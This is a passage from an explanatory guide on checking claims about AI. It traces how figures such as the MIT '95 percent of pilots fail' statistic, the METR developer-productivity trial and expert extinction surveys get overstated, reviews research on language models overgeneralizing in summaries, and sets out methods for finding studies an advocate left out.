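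By the time the figure reached the magazine, both the 10 percent assumption and the credit to CEPS had been dropped. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* repeated it in that form. The €3.3 billion is one year's cost for the world, while 10 percent of €31 billion, or €3.1 billion, is five years' cost for the EU. The amounts are close enough that a hurried reader might mistakenly think the first confirms CEPS's correction.

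### "95 percent of AI pilots fail"

People who think AI is oversold also have a figure they often quote. In August 2025, Estrada reported in Fortune that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing (*MIT report*, 2025). Three days later, also in Fortune, Kahn linked the finding to a fall in technology shares (*An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, 2025). The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, an MIT project that builds infrastructure for AI agents.

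Challapally and colleagues asked organizations how far they had got with custom or task-specific AI tools. Sixty percent had investigated such tools, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had "successfully implemented" one. The 95 percent failure rate therefore includes the 80 percent of organizations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, 5 of every 20 succeeded, so the failure rate was 75 percent.

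Fortune's mistake was already in the report. The report's summary states that 95 percent of organizations get no return from generative AI, then that only 5 percent of "integrated AI pilots" extract millions in value. The text beside the chart calls 95 percent the "failure rate for enterprise AI solutions." These are three different claims, and the chart supports none of them as worded.

The report also uses inconsistent denominators. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, it divides the number of organizations that implemented one by the number that piloted one, and gets a success rate of about 83 percent (the rounded figures on the chart give 80). For custom tools, it divides by all organizations and gets 5 percent. When both rates are calculated per pilot, chatbots still do better, but the rates are 80 percent for chatbots and 25 percent for custom tools.

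A custom tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" improvement in productivity or profit. A tool with a modest benefit would count as a failure, so the data can't show that 95 percent of organizations got nothing. But the standard also relies on people's impressions, and an executive who bought a tool may overrate it.

Even the 25 percent counts organizations, not pilots, and one organization may run several pilots. If each of the 20 organizations ran five pilots and five organizations had one success each, then 5 of 100 pilots would have succeeded, and the Fortune headline would happen to be true. The researchers' interview script included questions about how many pilots each organization had launched and how many it had deployed at scale, but the report does not publish the answers, so readers cannot calculate the pilot success rate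 from it.

Another passage makes the 95 percent harder to believe. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, and tools built in-house about 33 percent. If so, the overall rate must lie between 33 and 67 percent. "Deployment" may be a looser standard than success, which would explain part of the gap. But a table on the same page gives nearly identical numbers under the heading "% of Deployments," which would mean that two thirds of all deployments came from partnerships, a different claim. The researchers also concede that they lack precise data on how many projects of each kind organizations attempted, which they would need to calculate a success rate. Kahn then misread the comparison, writing that in-house tools succeeded "one-third as often" as bought ones, when the report's figures show about half as often.

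The sample was small. The researchers interviewed people from 52 organizations, surveyed 153 leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. Kahn's article instead gives the totals as 150 interviews and 350 survey responses. According to the report, the chart's figures come from interviews, and sample sizes vary. If all 52 organizations are in the chart, about ten ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. For three successes in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 7 to 65 percent, even before accounting for the sample not being random.

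In a podcast episode about the claim, Wiblin (2026) makes the point about denominators and adds that all four authors develop or sell the kind of AI agent technology that the report recommends. Kahn had also mentioned NANDA's possible incentive, but saw no sign that it had skewed the results.

Wiblin's version also needs checking. Wiblin says a quarter of custom tools rapidly turn a profit, but the report counted organizations rather than tools, and it included productivity gains as well as profit. Wiblin also writes in a summary that over 90 percent of staff regularly use tools like ChatGPT. According to the report's text, workers at over 90 percent of companies do so, though one of the report's own charts also gives the figure as a share of staff.

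From the report, an assistant could safely conclude at most something like "In a small sample from the first half of 2025, about a quarter of the organizations that had piloted a custom generative AI tool reported a marked and lasting benefit."

### How well models make this check

In November 2026 Liu and colleagues published VeriCite, a dataset of 1,453 citations for testing whether language models can detect citations that misrepresent their sources. Each item pairs a sentence that cites a paper with the passage from the paper that should support it. Most of the papers are about machine learning. The model has to classify each citation as correct or as containing one of nine kinds of error.

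The table lists each class with the range of F1 scores for eight models, all of which reasoned before answering. F1 combines the share of a class's items that a model found with how often it was right when it named that class. A perfect score is 1.

| Class | What is wrong | Items | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Nothing | 504 | 0.78–0.86 |
| No evidence | The source has nothing to support the claim | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
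| Entity error | A name, place or other detail has changed | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Opposite | The claim reverses the finding | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Numeric error | A key number has changed | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Over-generalization | The claim is broader than the finding | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Over-specific | The claim is narrower than the finding | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Tortured phrase | An odd phrase replaces a standard term | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
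| Partial evidence | The source supports only part of the claim | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Other | Anything else | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |

Qwen-3.5 scored highest, averaging 0.60 over the ten classes, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.59. The models easily detect off-topic sources and are fairly good at detecting altered numbers. They do much worse on the kinds of error in the two cases above. CDI's claim about "all AI spending" is an over-generalization. DIGITALEUROPE's apparent swap of the world for Europe would be an entity error, as would Fortune's swap of organizations for pilots. A model can also lose points by detecting a problem but choosing the wrong label, so a low score doesn't always mean that it accepted a bad citation.

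For a summary, noticing a citation error matters more than naming its type, so Liu and colleagues also merged the nine error classes into one. They report scores of 0.92 to 0.97 for telling correct citations from incorrect ones, but these scores are inconsistent with the table. The merged score is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct citations and one for incorrect ones, and merging the error classes does not change the first. Qwen-3.6-Plus scored 0.86 on correct citations, so even a perfect 1 on incorrect ones would give it 0.93, yet its reported score is 0.96. All eight models show the same discrepancy. The scores in the table do average out to the published ten-class results, which suggests that the merged scores are wrong. The true values are probably in the 0.80s, which would mean the models are noticeably worse at this basic judgement than the paper reports.

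Reasoning before answering helped most with the subtle errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 0.03 to 0.39 on over-generalization when it reasoned first. Across the seven models the researchers could test with and without reasoning, the ten-class average rose by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Claude-Sonnet-5.5 was the exception and did slightly worse with reasoning.

Some of the "mistakes" are debatable. In one item, the source reports 1,593 annotations in a new dataset and 1,315 in an old one, and the citing sentence gives the difference as 300. The annotators marked this as a numeric error, but Claude-Sonnet-5.5 calculated the difference as 278 and accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation. Many readers would too, and rounding €31.3 billion to €31 billion misleads nobody. The two annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement,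 they scored 0.76 on a sample of 15 altered citations and 0.63 on another of 49.

The real task is harder than this test. The researchers created the errors by altering sentences, so real errors may be less obvious. They also gave each model the right passage, which an assistant would have to find. In the CEPS study, the 10 percent assumption comes eight pages after the 17 percent figure. An assistant that retrieved only the page with the 17 percent would find that figure but could easily miss the assumption, which changes the total tenfold. It should therefore read the whole calculation, including the table headings and the pages on assumptions, before it reports that a source supports a figure.

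## Checking whether a study supports a claim as broad as the one made

An advocate can copy a figure exactly, with the right unit and denominator, and still use it to support a claim far broader than the study. Once an assistant has traced the figure, it should compare the claim with the study on six points:

1. People: who took part, and whom does the claim cover?
2. Task: what did they do, and is the claim about the same kind of work?
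3. AI system: which model or tool did they use, and how old is it?
4. Setting: where did they work, and under what rules?
5. Outcome: what did the researchers measure?
6. Size and time span: how large and how certain was the effect, and how long did the researchers follow it?

The third point matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a company may replace a model before the researchers who tested it publish their results.

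Readers can easily miss that a claim concerns a different outcome from the one a study measured. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied AI coding tools using records of coding, project work and meetings from 718 firms. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not pass fully through to the firms' software output or to employment. Code review became a bottleneck with AI agents, which can carry out longer tasks on their own. Reviews took longer, and more of the updates needed revision. The coding result alone therefore does not prove an equal rise in software output, as an optimist might claim, or equal job losses, as a campaigner might.

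### When a finding carries over to new cases

A difference on one of the six points matters when it would probably change the result.

Knowing why an effect occurs helps in judging how widely it applies. If slow code review holds back the firms in Chen and Stratton's data, a bank that makes an engineer approve every change should expect the same problem, even if the data include no banks, but a hobbyist who works alone need not. Similar results from several settings also help if the settings differ on the point in dispute. Ten trials with students give little reason to expect the same result from professionals, while three trials that covered students, new employees and senior engineers would give much more.

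Sometimes a difference between the study and the claim strengthens the claim. If a study shows that amateurs can break a model's safeguards, experts almost certainly can too, even though none took part.

A study gives weak support to a broader claim when the claim extends the finding to cases that differ in something the researchers think caused the result, or when earlier studies found different results in different settings. If an advocate doesn't explain why the finding should generalize, an assistant should look for a reason before objecting, since there may be a good one that the advocate had no room to state.

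### From a benchmark score to a general ability

AI companies often test a model on a narrow set of questions and then claim it has a broad ability such as "reasoning." *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. It distinguishes a criterion, such as accuracy in arithmetic, which a test can measure directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which can't be measured directly.

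To answer the third question, they look at five kinds of validity. Content validity is about whether the test covers all the relevant cases, and criterion validity is about whether its results agree with an established standard. Construct validity is about whether the test measures the intended ability or something else, such as skill at taking tests. External validity is about whether the results hold in other settings, and consequential validity is about what happens when people act on the scores.

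GPQA is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65 percent of the time. A high score might be used to support three claims. The narrowest is that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and GPQA mostly supports it. The next is that a model can answer such questions across specialized scientific fields. Supporting that claim would take more evidence, such as results from medicine, engineering and open-ended questions. The broadest claim, that the model has general graduate-level reasoning ability, is largely unsupported. A developer who wanted to defend it would need results from outside science, such as logical puzzles or philosophical reasoning, and a comparison with other tests of reasoning.

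Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings subjective, and a reader could reasonably think that physics questions reveal more about engineering than the ratings allow. Their conclusion is also only about what GPQA can show, not what models can do. The brief dates from September 2025, and other evidence may well show that a current model reasons at graduate level. When a claim is broader than its citation supports, an assistant should say that the cited test does not show the claim, rather than that the claim is false.

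Tests on real work can narrow the gap between what a study measures and a broad claim about AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organization. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities. This result is a good reason not to treat a top score on such an index as proof that a model can replace an employee. But sceptics who cite the study also have to check that it supports their claim, because it covers only one organization's tasks and standard, and a model that falls short of that standard may still be very useful.

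The mistake can also make regulation too loose or too strict. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a benchmark that misses what matters for safety could lead to false confidence in an unsafe system or needless limits on a safe one. A campaigner who treats a high score on biology questions as proof that a model can help build a weapon makes the same mistake as a company that treats the score as proof of scientific talent.

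### "AI slows programmers down"

AI sceptics often cite a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The critic Gary Marcus reported it under a fairly careful headline, *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*. In a discussion of *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter made the much broader claim that AI was more likely to slow developers down than speed them up, except for "the most incompetent programmers" doing the most standard tasks.

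Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the trial. Sixteen developers listed real jobs that needed doing on software projects they already worked on, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each job, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then assigned the job at random, usually with a simulated coin toss, to one of two conditions. In one, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. In the other, the developer could not use generative AI. The researchers wanted to know:

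change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The researchers used the forecasts to adjust for the difficulty of each job, and found that jobs took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

The table compares the trial with the claim that AI slows programmers down.

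| Point | The trial | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16 experienced developers, with an average of five years on the project | All programmers |
| Task | 246 jobs, averaging two hours | All programming |
| AI system | Mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, February to June 2025 | AI of any date |
| Setting | Mature open-source projects, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, with high quality standards | Any workplace |
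| Outcome | Hours that developers reported for each job | Productivity in general |
| Size and time span | 19 percent longer (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), over a few months | A lasting slowdown of unstated size |

Random assignment makes the trial good evidence about these developers and these jobs. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of the apparent causes were specific to the setting. They state that the result does not rule out AI being useful in other realistic settings, or later models speeding up the same developers.

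METR anticipated the misreading. In an account of how it presented the trial, METR (2025) explains that it considered leading with the developers' misjudgement, because the evidence for that was stronger and seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. It kept the slowdown in the title of its main chart because it had measured a real effect, and it filled the title and subtitle with details of who took part. METR had learned to do this after many readers took its earlier work on the length of tasks that AI can complete to be about all tasks, although it meant only software tasks that a program can score.

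A reanalysis on LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates how much the result might differ in other groups. If the effect of AI varied between groups as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, a repeat of the trial could plausibly find that tasks take anywhere from 55 percent less time with AI to 193 percent more. The post estimates a 66 to 79 percent probability of a slowdown. These numbers rely on an amount of variation taken from other fields, but they show that we can learn little about other people from one trial of 16.

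AI optimists can overgeneralize just as much from an older trial. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a trial in which programmers were asked to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, some with the help of GitHub Copilot. Becker and colleagues, who give the speedup as 56 percent, object that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled much of the material in the model's training data. An advocate who turns the result into "AI makes programmers 56 percent faster" claims more than the trial supports, because it tested only one simple task and a system that is now old.

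METR's newer evidence points away from a slowdown. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new developers 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero.

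METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The missing developers and tasks are probably those for which AI saves the most time, so the true saving is likely larger than the estimates. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to keep people who disliked the conditions.

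Writers misread this update in both directions. In *METR's February 2026 Update*, Moon (2026) wrote that the update confirmed the 19 percent slowdown. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) describes posts that announced an 18 percent productivity boost. Those posts apparently used the estimate for the ten returning developers and omitted its wide interval and METR's warning.

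METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and the developers in its 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more. It could inspect the public output of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

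METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a program for training AI run faster. Those who used the model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had one model or the other, the pilot can't show how long the work would take without AI.

An assistant could write: "In early 2025, AI tools slowed 16 experienced developers by about 19 percent on large projects they knew well. METR thinks later tools probably speed developers up, but it has no reliable estimate of how much."

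### "Experts put the risk of extinction at 10 percent"

Safety campaigners can similarly make claims broader than a survey supports. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues invited about 18,500 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal to make forecasts about AI. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent, and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

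Suppose a campaigner writes, "AI experts put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 percent." The survey asked about a broader outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Someone who expected people to survive but permanently lose control of their future could give a high number.

The 10 percent figure also depends on the question's wording, which varied between respondents. The median answer was 5 percent among those asked about future AI advances in general and 10 percent among those asked about a human inability to control future AI systems. The second danger is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. The most likely explanations are that the two groups happened to differ or that mentioning loss of control made the danger easier to imagine. Either way, the answers are better evidence that many researchers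 are worried than of how likely either danger is.

A median also doesn't show how widely the answers varied. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. The means ranged from about 14 to 19 percent, well above the medians, because some respondents gave very high numbers.

An opponent of regulation could quote the same survey's finding that about 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but leave out that 48 percent of those optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

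The low response rate is a reason for caution, but we can't tell from it which way the results might be skewed, since either worried researchers or enthusiasts may have been keener to respond. A deeper problem is that respondents qualified by publishing at a leading conference. This shows they can do AI research, which helps somewhat in forecasting AI's long-term effect on humanity, but perhaps not much. METR could check its developers' beliefs against the hours they recorded, but nobody can check forecasts of extinction that way.

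The answers are also three years old and predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Researchers may have become more or less worried since, so an assistant should look for a later survey before presenting these numbers as current opinion. If it uses them, it could write, "In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording, and answers varied widely."

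### How models broaden findings themselves

An assistant can overstate a finding even when the advocate has stated it correctly. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 language models with the original scientific texts. The study looked for three signs of a broad conclusion: a statement about a whole category of people or things without a number or qualifier, a result stated in the present tense, and a recommendation to act.

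In one case, researchers found that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option." It left out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When models were given a simple request for a summary, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion varied greatly: 89 for Llama 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the abstracts. There may still be a difference, since 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained a broad conclusion, twice as many as the abstracts.

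The scope of the paper's most quotable result also needs checking. The abstract mentions 4,900 summaries and 10 models, then reports that model summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to contain broad generalizations. But the comparison with human summaries covers only 600 of the model summaries, all of medical articles, by three models: GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The human summaries came from NEJM Journal Watch, where specialists write for other specialists. Press officers or journalists might have generalized more.

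"Five times more likely" is also misleading if read in the everyday sense. The figure of 4.85 (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70) is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of the specialists' summaries had a broad conclusion, their odds would be 1 and the models' odds would be 4.85. That means 83 percent of the models' summaries would have a broad conclusion, about 1.7 times the specialists' share. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of shares is even larger for Llama 3.3 70B. Peters and Chin-Yee describe it as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to generalize, but 89 is only about four and a half times 20.

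They counted changing "coffee did not cause" to "coffee does not cause" as broadening, which is a strict standard because few readers would be misled by the change. But they were lenient in treating the original text as correct, since scientists generalize too. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a broad conclusion. A summary can match such an abstract and still claim more than the data show, so an assistant should also check the methods and results.

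When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. DeepSeek's count on the medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Lowering the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent.

### Claim smoothing by research agents

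Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025, and each summary covered a single text. The legislative aide who wants to know whether safety audits work needs an assistant that can combine many texts. In October 2026, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett tested newer systems on this harder task in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They call a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several sources and has some support in the evidence, but is stronger or broader than the evidence justifies.

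One agent wrote that a technique for training models on data held by separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the agent's sources, the technique reduces the problem of uneven data and the risk to privacy but doesn't eliminate either.

Singha Roy and colleagues' method, SmoothScore, uses language models at every stage. One picks out the main conclusions of a report. For each conclusion, a "support agent" searches the documents that the report cites for evidence in favour, and a "skeptic agent" searches the same documents for limits, conditions and contrary results. The system then groups the evidence by topic, such as cost. Finally, a judge model scores the conclusion from 1, for no smoothing, to 5. The researchers regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe.

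They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The table gives the results for the largest set, ResearcherBench.

| System | Mean score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 1.93 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 1.95 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% |
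| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% |

The ranking was similar on the other three sets, with the two GPT models lowest and Gemini highest. The exact percentages are less certain. Two people scored 73 of the claims without knowing which system had written them, and they gave the same score 58 percent of the time. The judge model matched the first person's score 56 percent of the time. But of the claims the judge scored 3 or more, that person agreed on only 62 percent, so the judge may flag too many claims, though it may also miss others.

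Even researchers who study smoothing can smooth the findings they cite. Singha Roy and colleagues write that Peters and Chin-Yee found model summaries nearly five times more likely than human ones to overgeneralize, but they don't mention that this result applies only to three models and to medical articles.

This happens partly because the agents rarely read what they cite. Luna opened 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. Excerpts that short have little room for a study's limitations.

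Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and instructions to match each claim to its evidence. The share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Neither change alone did nearly as much. For Luna, the instructions alone lowered the mean score from 1.95 to 1.88 and the documents alone lowered it to 1.80, while both together lowered it to 1.52. This may help explain why simply asking for accuracy failed in the earlier study, although those models were given the text.

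The wording of the user's question also affects the answer. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when the agent was asked which of two approaches was more promising, because it dropped qualifications to justify its choice. An aide who asks "Do audits work or not?" may also get an answer without the qualifications. Asking "For which companies and which failures have audits worked?" makes it easier for the model to report mixed evidence.

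### Rebuilding the faulty step

An assistant that says a claim goes too far should be able to identify where. Two datasets from 2024 break this task down, using false health claims that cite real papers. The first, *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024), contains 184 such claims from fact-checking articles, along with the reasoning that would lead from each paper to the claim.

One claim was that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The cited paper did report that chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus. But the researchers had worked with cells in a laboratory, and with the virus that caused the earlier SARS outbreak. To get from the paper to the claim, a reader has to assume that a drug that works in cells will work in people, that the two viruses respond alike, and that chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine have the same effect. In outline:

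accurate finding + unstated false assumptions → claim

The accurate finding alone does not support the claim. A model has to state each missing assumption and name the kind of fallacy involved. This is hard even for people. On average, a single annotator found 72.5 percent of the gaps in the final version of an argument. In a summary, the fallacy label matters much less than the assumption, and the choice of label is partly subjective. For example, treating the two viruses as alike could count as a false equivalence or as an ambiguous use of the word "coronavirus."

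In the first dataset, models worked from short paraphrases that made the gaps fairly easy to spot. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the second, MissciPlus, which links 114 of the arguments to passages from the papers themselves. GPT-4 accepted about 4 percent of the false claims as true when given no evidence, and 27 percent when given the relevant passages. For Llama 3, the share rose from 8 to 44 percent. The models seem to have taken a passage on the right subject as support for the claim.

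These models are now old, and the claims were all about health, so the percentages are no guide to how a current assistant would read about AI policy, but the finding about false alarms is still useful. In preliminary experiments, Glockner and colleagues found that models reported fallacies in 85 to 99 percent of the false claims, but also in 78 to 99 percent of true ones. An aide would learn almost nothing from these reports, and testers who used only false claims would never notice the problem.

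Glockner and colleagues point out that their prompts asked which fallacies applied, without asking whether any did. The six-point check can go wrong in the same way, because a model told to find differences between a study and a claim will always find some. The assistant should also ask whether each difference gives a reason to expect a different result. If none does, it should let the claim stand.

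## Finding the studies that were left out

Checking a report's footnotes won't reveal the studies it leaves out. Suppose a campaign group cites five studies of whether companion chatbots harm teenagers, and all five found harm. The list is complete if nobody has published any others, but badly selective if researchers have published 20 comparable studies and 12 found no harm.

An assistant that has only the report can't tell whether the writer cherry-picked studies, because it doesn't know what other studies exist. Even if every cited study agrees, that is little proof of cherry-picking. Nearly all good studies of smoking and lung cancer find a link, so a fair list of them would look one-sided too.

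### A search that favours neither side

To find the missing half, an assistant has to search, and a careless search can reproduce the advocate's selection. Six steps reduce that risk:

1. Restate the question so that it doesn't assume either side's answer.
2. Decide what counts as a relevant study before searching.
3. Search for each possible answer, and for rival explanations.
4. Look first for systematic reviews.
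5. Follow later papers that cite the advocate's sources.
6. Compare the studies the advocate cited with everything the search found.

If a report says AI is destroying the first jobs of a generation, a neutral version of the question would be: "Since 2022, how has employment of people in their early twenties changed in occupations where AI can do much of the work, compared with other occupations, and how much of the difference did AI cause?" This wording separates the difference in employment from its cause, and researchers may agree about one but not the other.

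The second step comes before the search because an assistant that has already seen the results can nearly always find a reason to drop an awkward one. For the jobs question, it might include any study that measures employment, hiring or pay with data from after ChatGPT's release, and exclude forecasts. It could also limit the search to the United States, but that would remove one of the main studies on the sceptical side. It should apply the same limits to both sides and tell the user what they are.

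A model searching for each possible answer would run "AI reduces entry-level hiring," "AI has no effect on employment," and "AI increases graduate hiring." This gives some protection when one side's pages dominate the results. Rival explanations need separate queries. According to McKinsey Quarterly, the consulting firm's magazine, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that remote work accounts for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, because it makes novices harder to train. A search for "AI" and "jobs" could easily miss research about remote work.

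A recent systematic review would save most of this effort, provided the assistant checks when the reviewers stopped searching. If the question is too new to have one, an ordinary review is a reasonable place to start, but its writers may have a position on the question. For example, a brief on AI and jobs from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found effects similar to those in a well-known Stanford study. One of that study's three researchers is a senior fellow at SIEPR, so an assistant should not rely on the brief alone.

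The introduction of a research paper is often a good place to find studies that were left out, because academics usually have to acknowledge work that disagrees with theirs. The Stanford study cites 15 other studies of the question in its main text, "finding a range of results," and nine more in a footnote. An assistant that opened this paper would find the titles of much of the opposing evidence.

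The fifth step is to look for later work, because a paper can't cite the replies to it. This search finds criticisms, failed attempts to repeat a result, and new versions of the paper. For example, critics of the Stanford study argued that higher interest rates could explain its result. The researchers answered in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, which an assistant would miss if it read only the original study.

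The assistant can stop when new searches return only studies it already has. It still won't have every study, since researchers who find no effect sometimes don't publish.

### The odds of a one-sided list

Once the assistant has the wider set, it can work out whether luck could explain the advocate's list. In the chatbot example, eight of the 20 comparable studies found harm, and the report cites five, all from those eight. There are 15,504 ways to choose five studies from 20 and 56 ways to choose five from eight:

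chance of an all-harm list = C(8,5) ÷ C(20,5) = 56 ÷ 15,504 = 0.36 percent

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Choosing one study at a time gives the same answer: 8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18 × 5/17 × 4/16. On average, a random list of five would include two studies that found harm.

A short list is much weaker evidence of selective citation. If the report had cited only two studies, there would be a 14.7 percent chance that a random selection would include only studies that found harm. The result also depends on which studies count as comparable. If the assistant ruled out eight of the studies that found no harm, 12 would remain, and the chance of an all-harm list of five would rise to 7.1 percent. An assistant that chose its criteria after seeing the results could make the same report's citations look either selective or representative.

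The 0.36 percent is the chance that a random choice would produce this list, not the chance that the group chose at random. A figure this low makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the group chose unfairly, because there can be good reasons to pick some studies over others. The five might be the newest studies and the only ones to cover current chatbots. They might be the best, such as the only five randomized trials. Or they might be the most relevant, if the bill concerns children under 16 and the other 15 studies looked at older teenagers.

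An assistant can test these explanations by applying each rule to all 20 studies. If the group chose the newest studies, no study it left out should be newer than one it cited. If it chose randomized trials, it should have cited every randomized trial among the 20. If no such rule produces the list, selection by result is the most likely explanation, though the group could have arrived at the same five through a one-sided search, without bad faith.

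The assistant should therefore report the count without commenting on motives: "The report cites five of the 20 comparable studies we found. All five found harm, while 12 of the other 15 did not." The count doesn't settle how much to discount the five studies, but the user needs it to work that out.

### Is AI reducing entry-level jobs?

Real disputes rarely involve 20 comparable studies that each give a yes-or-no result. For example, the main studies of whether AI is reducing entry-level employment use different data, measure different things and have changed between versions.

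The Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), provides the most detailed American evidence of a decline. It uses ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

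If the exposed group had kept pace, its employment would stand at 110 percent of the starting level. It stands at 89 percent, which is 19 percent below that figure. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

Firms mostly produced the gap by hiring fewer young people. Layoffs are an unlikely cause, because young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. The decline in young people's employment was also concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help with the tasks. That pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is a cause, since it isn't obvious why interest rates would produce it.

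Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as "early, descriptive indicators" and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. They give three main reasons for caution.

The first is education. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. It's hard to know which figure to prefer. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, which would favor the adjusted figure. But AI may be best at what a degree teaches, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

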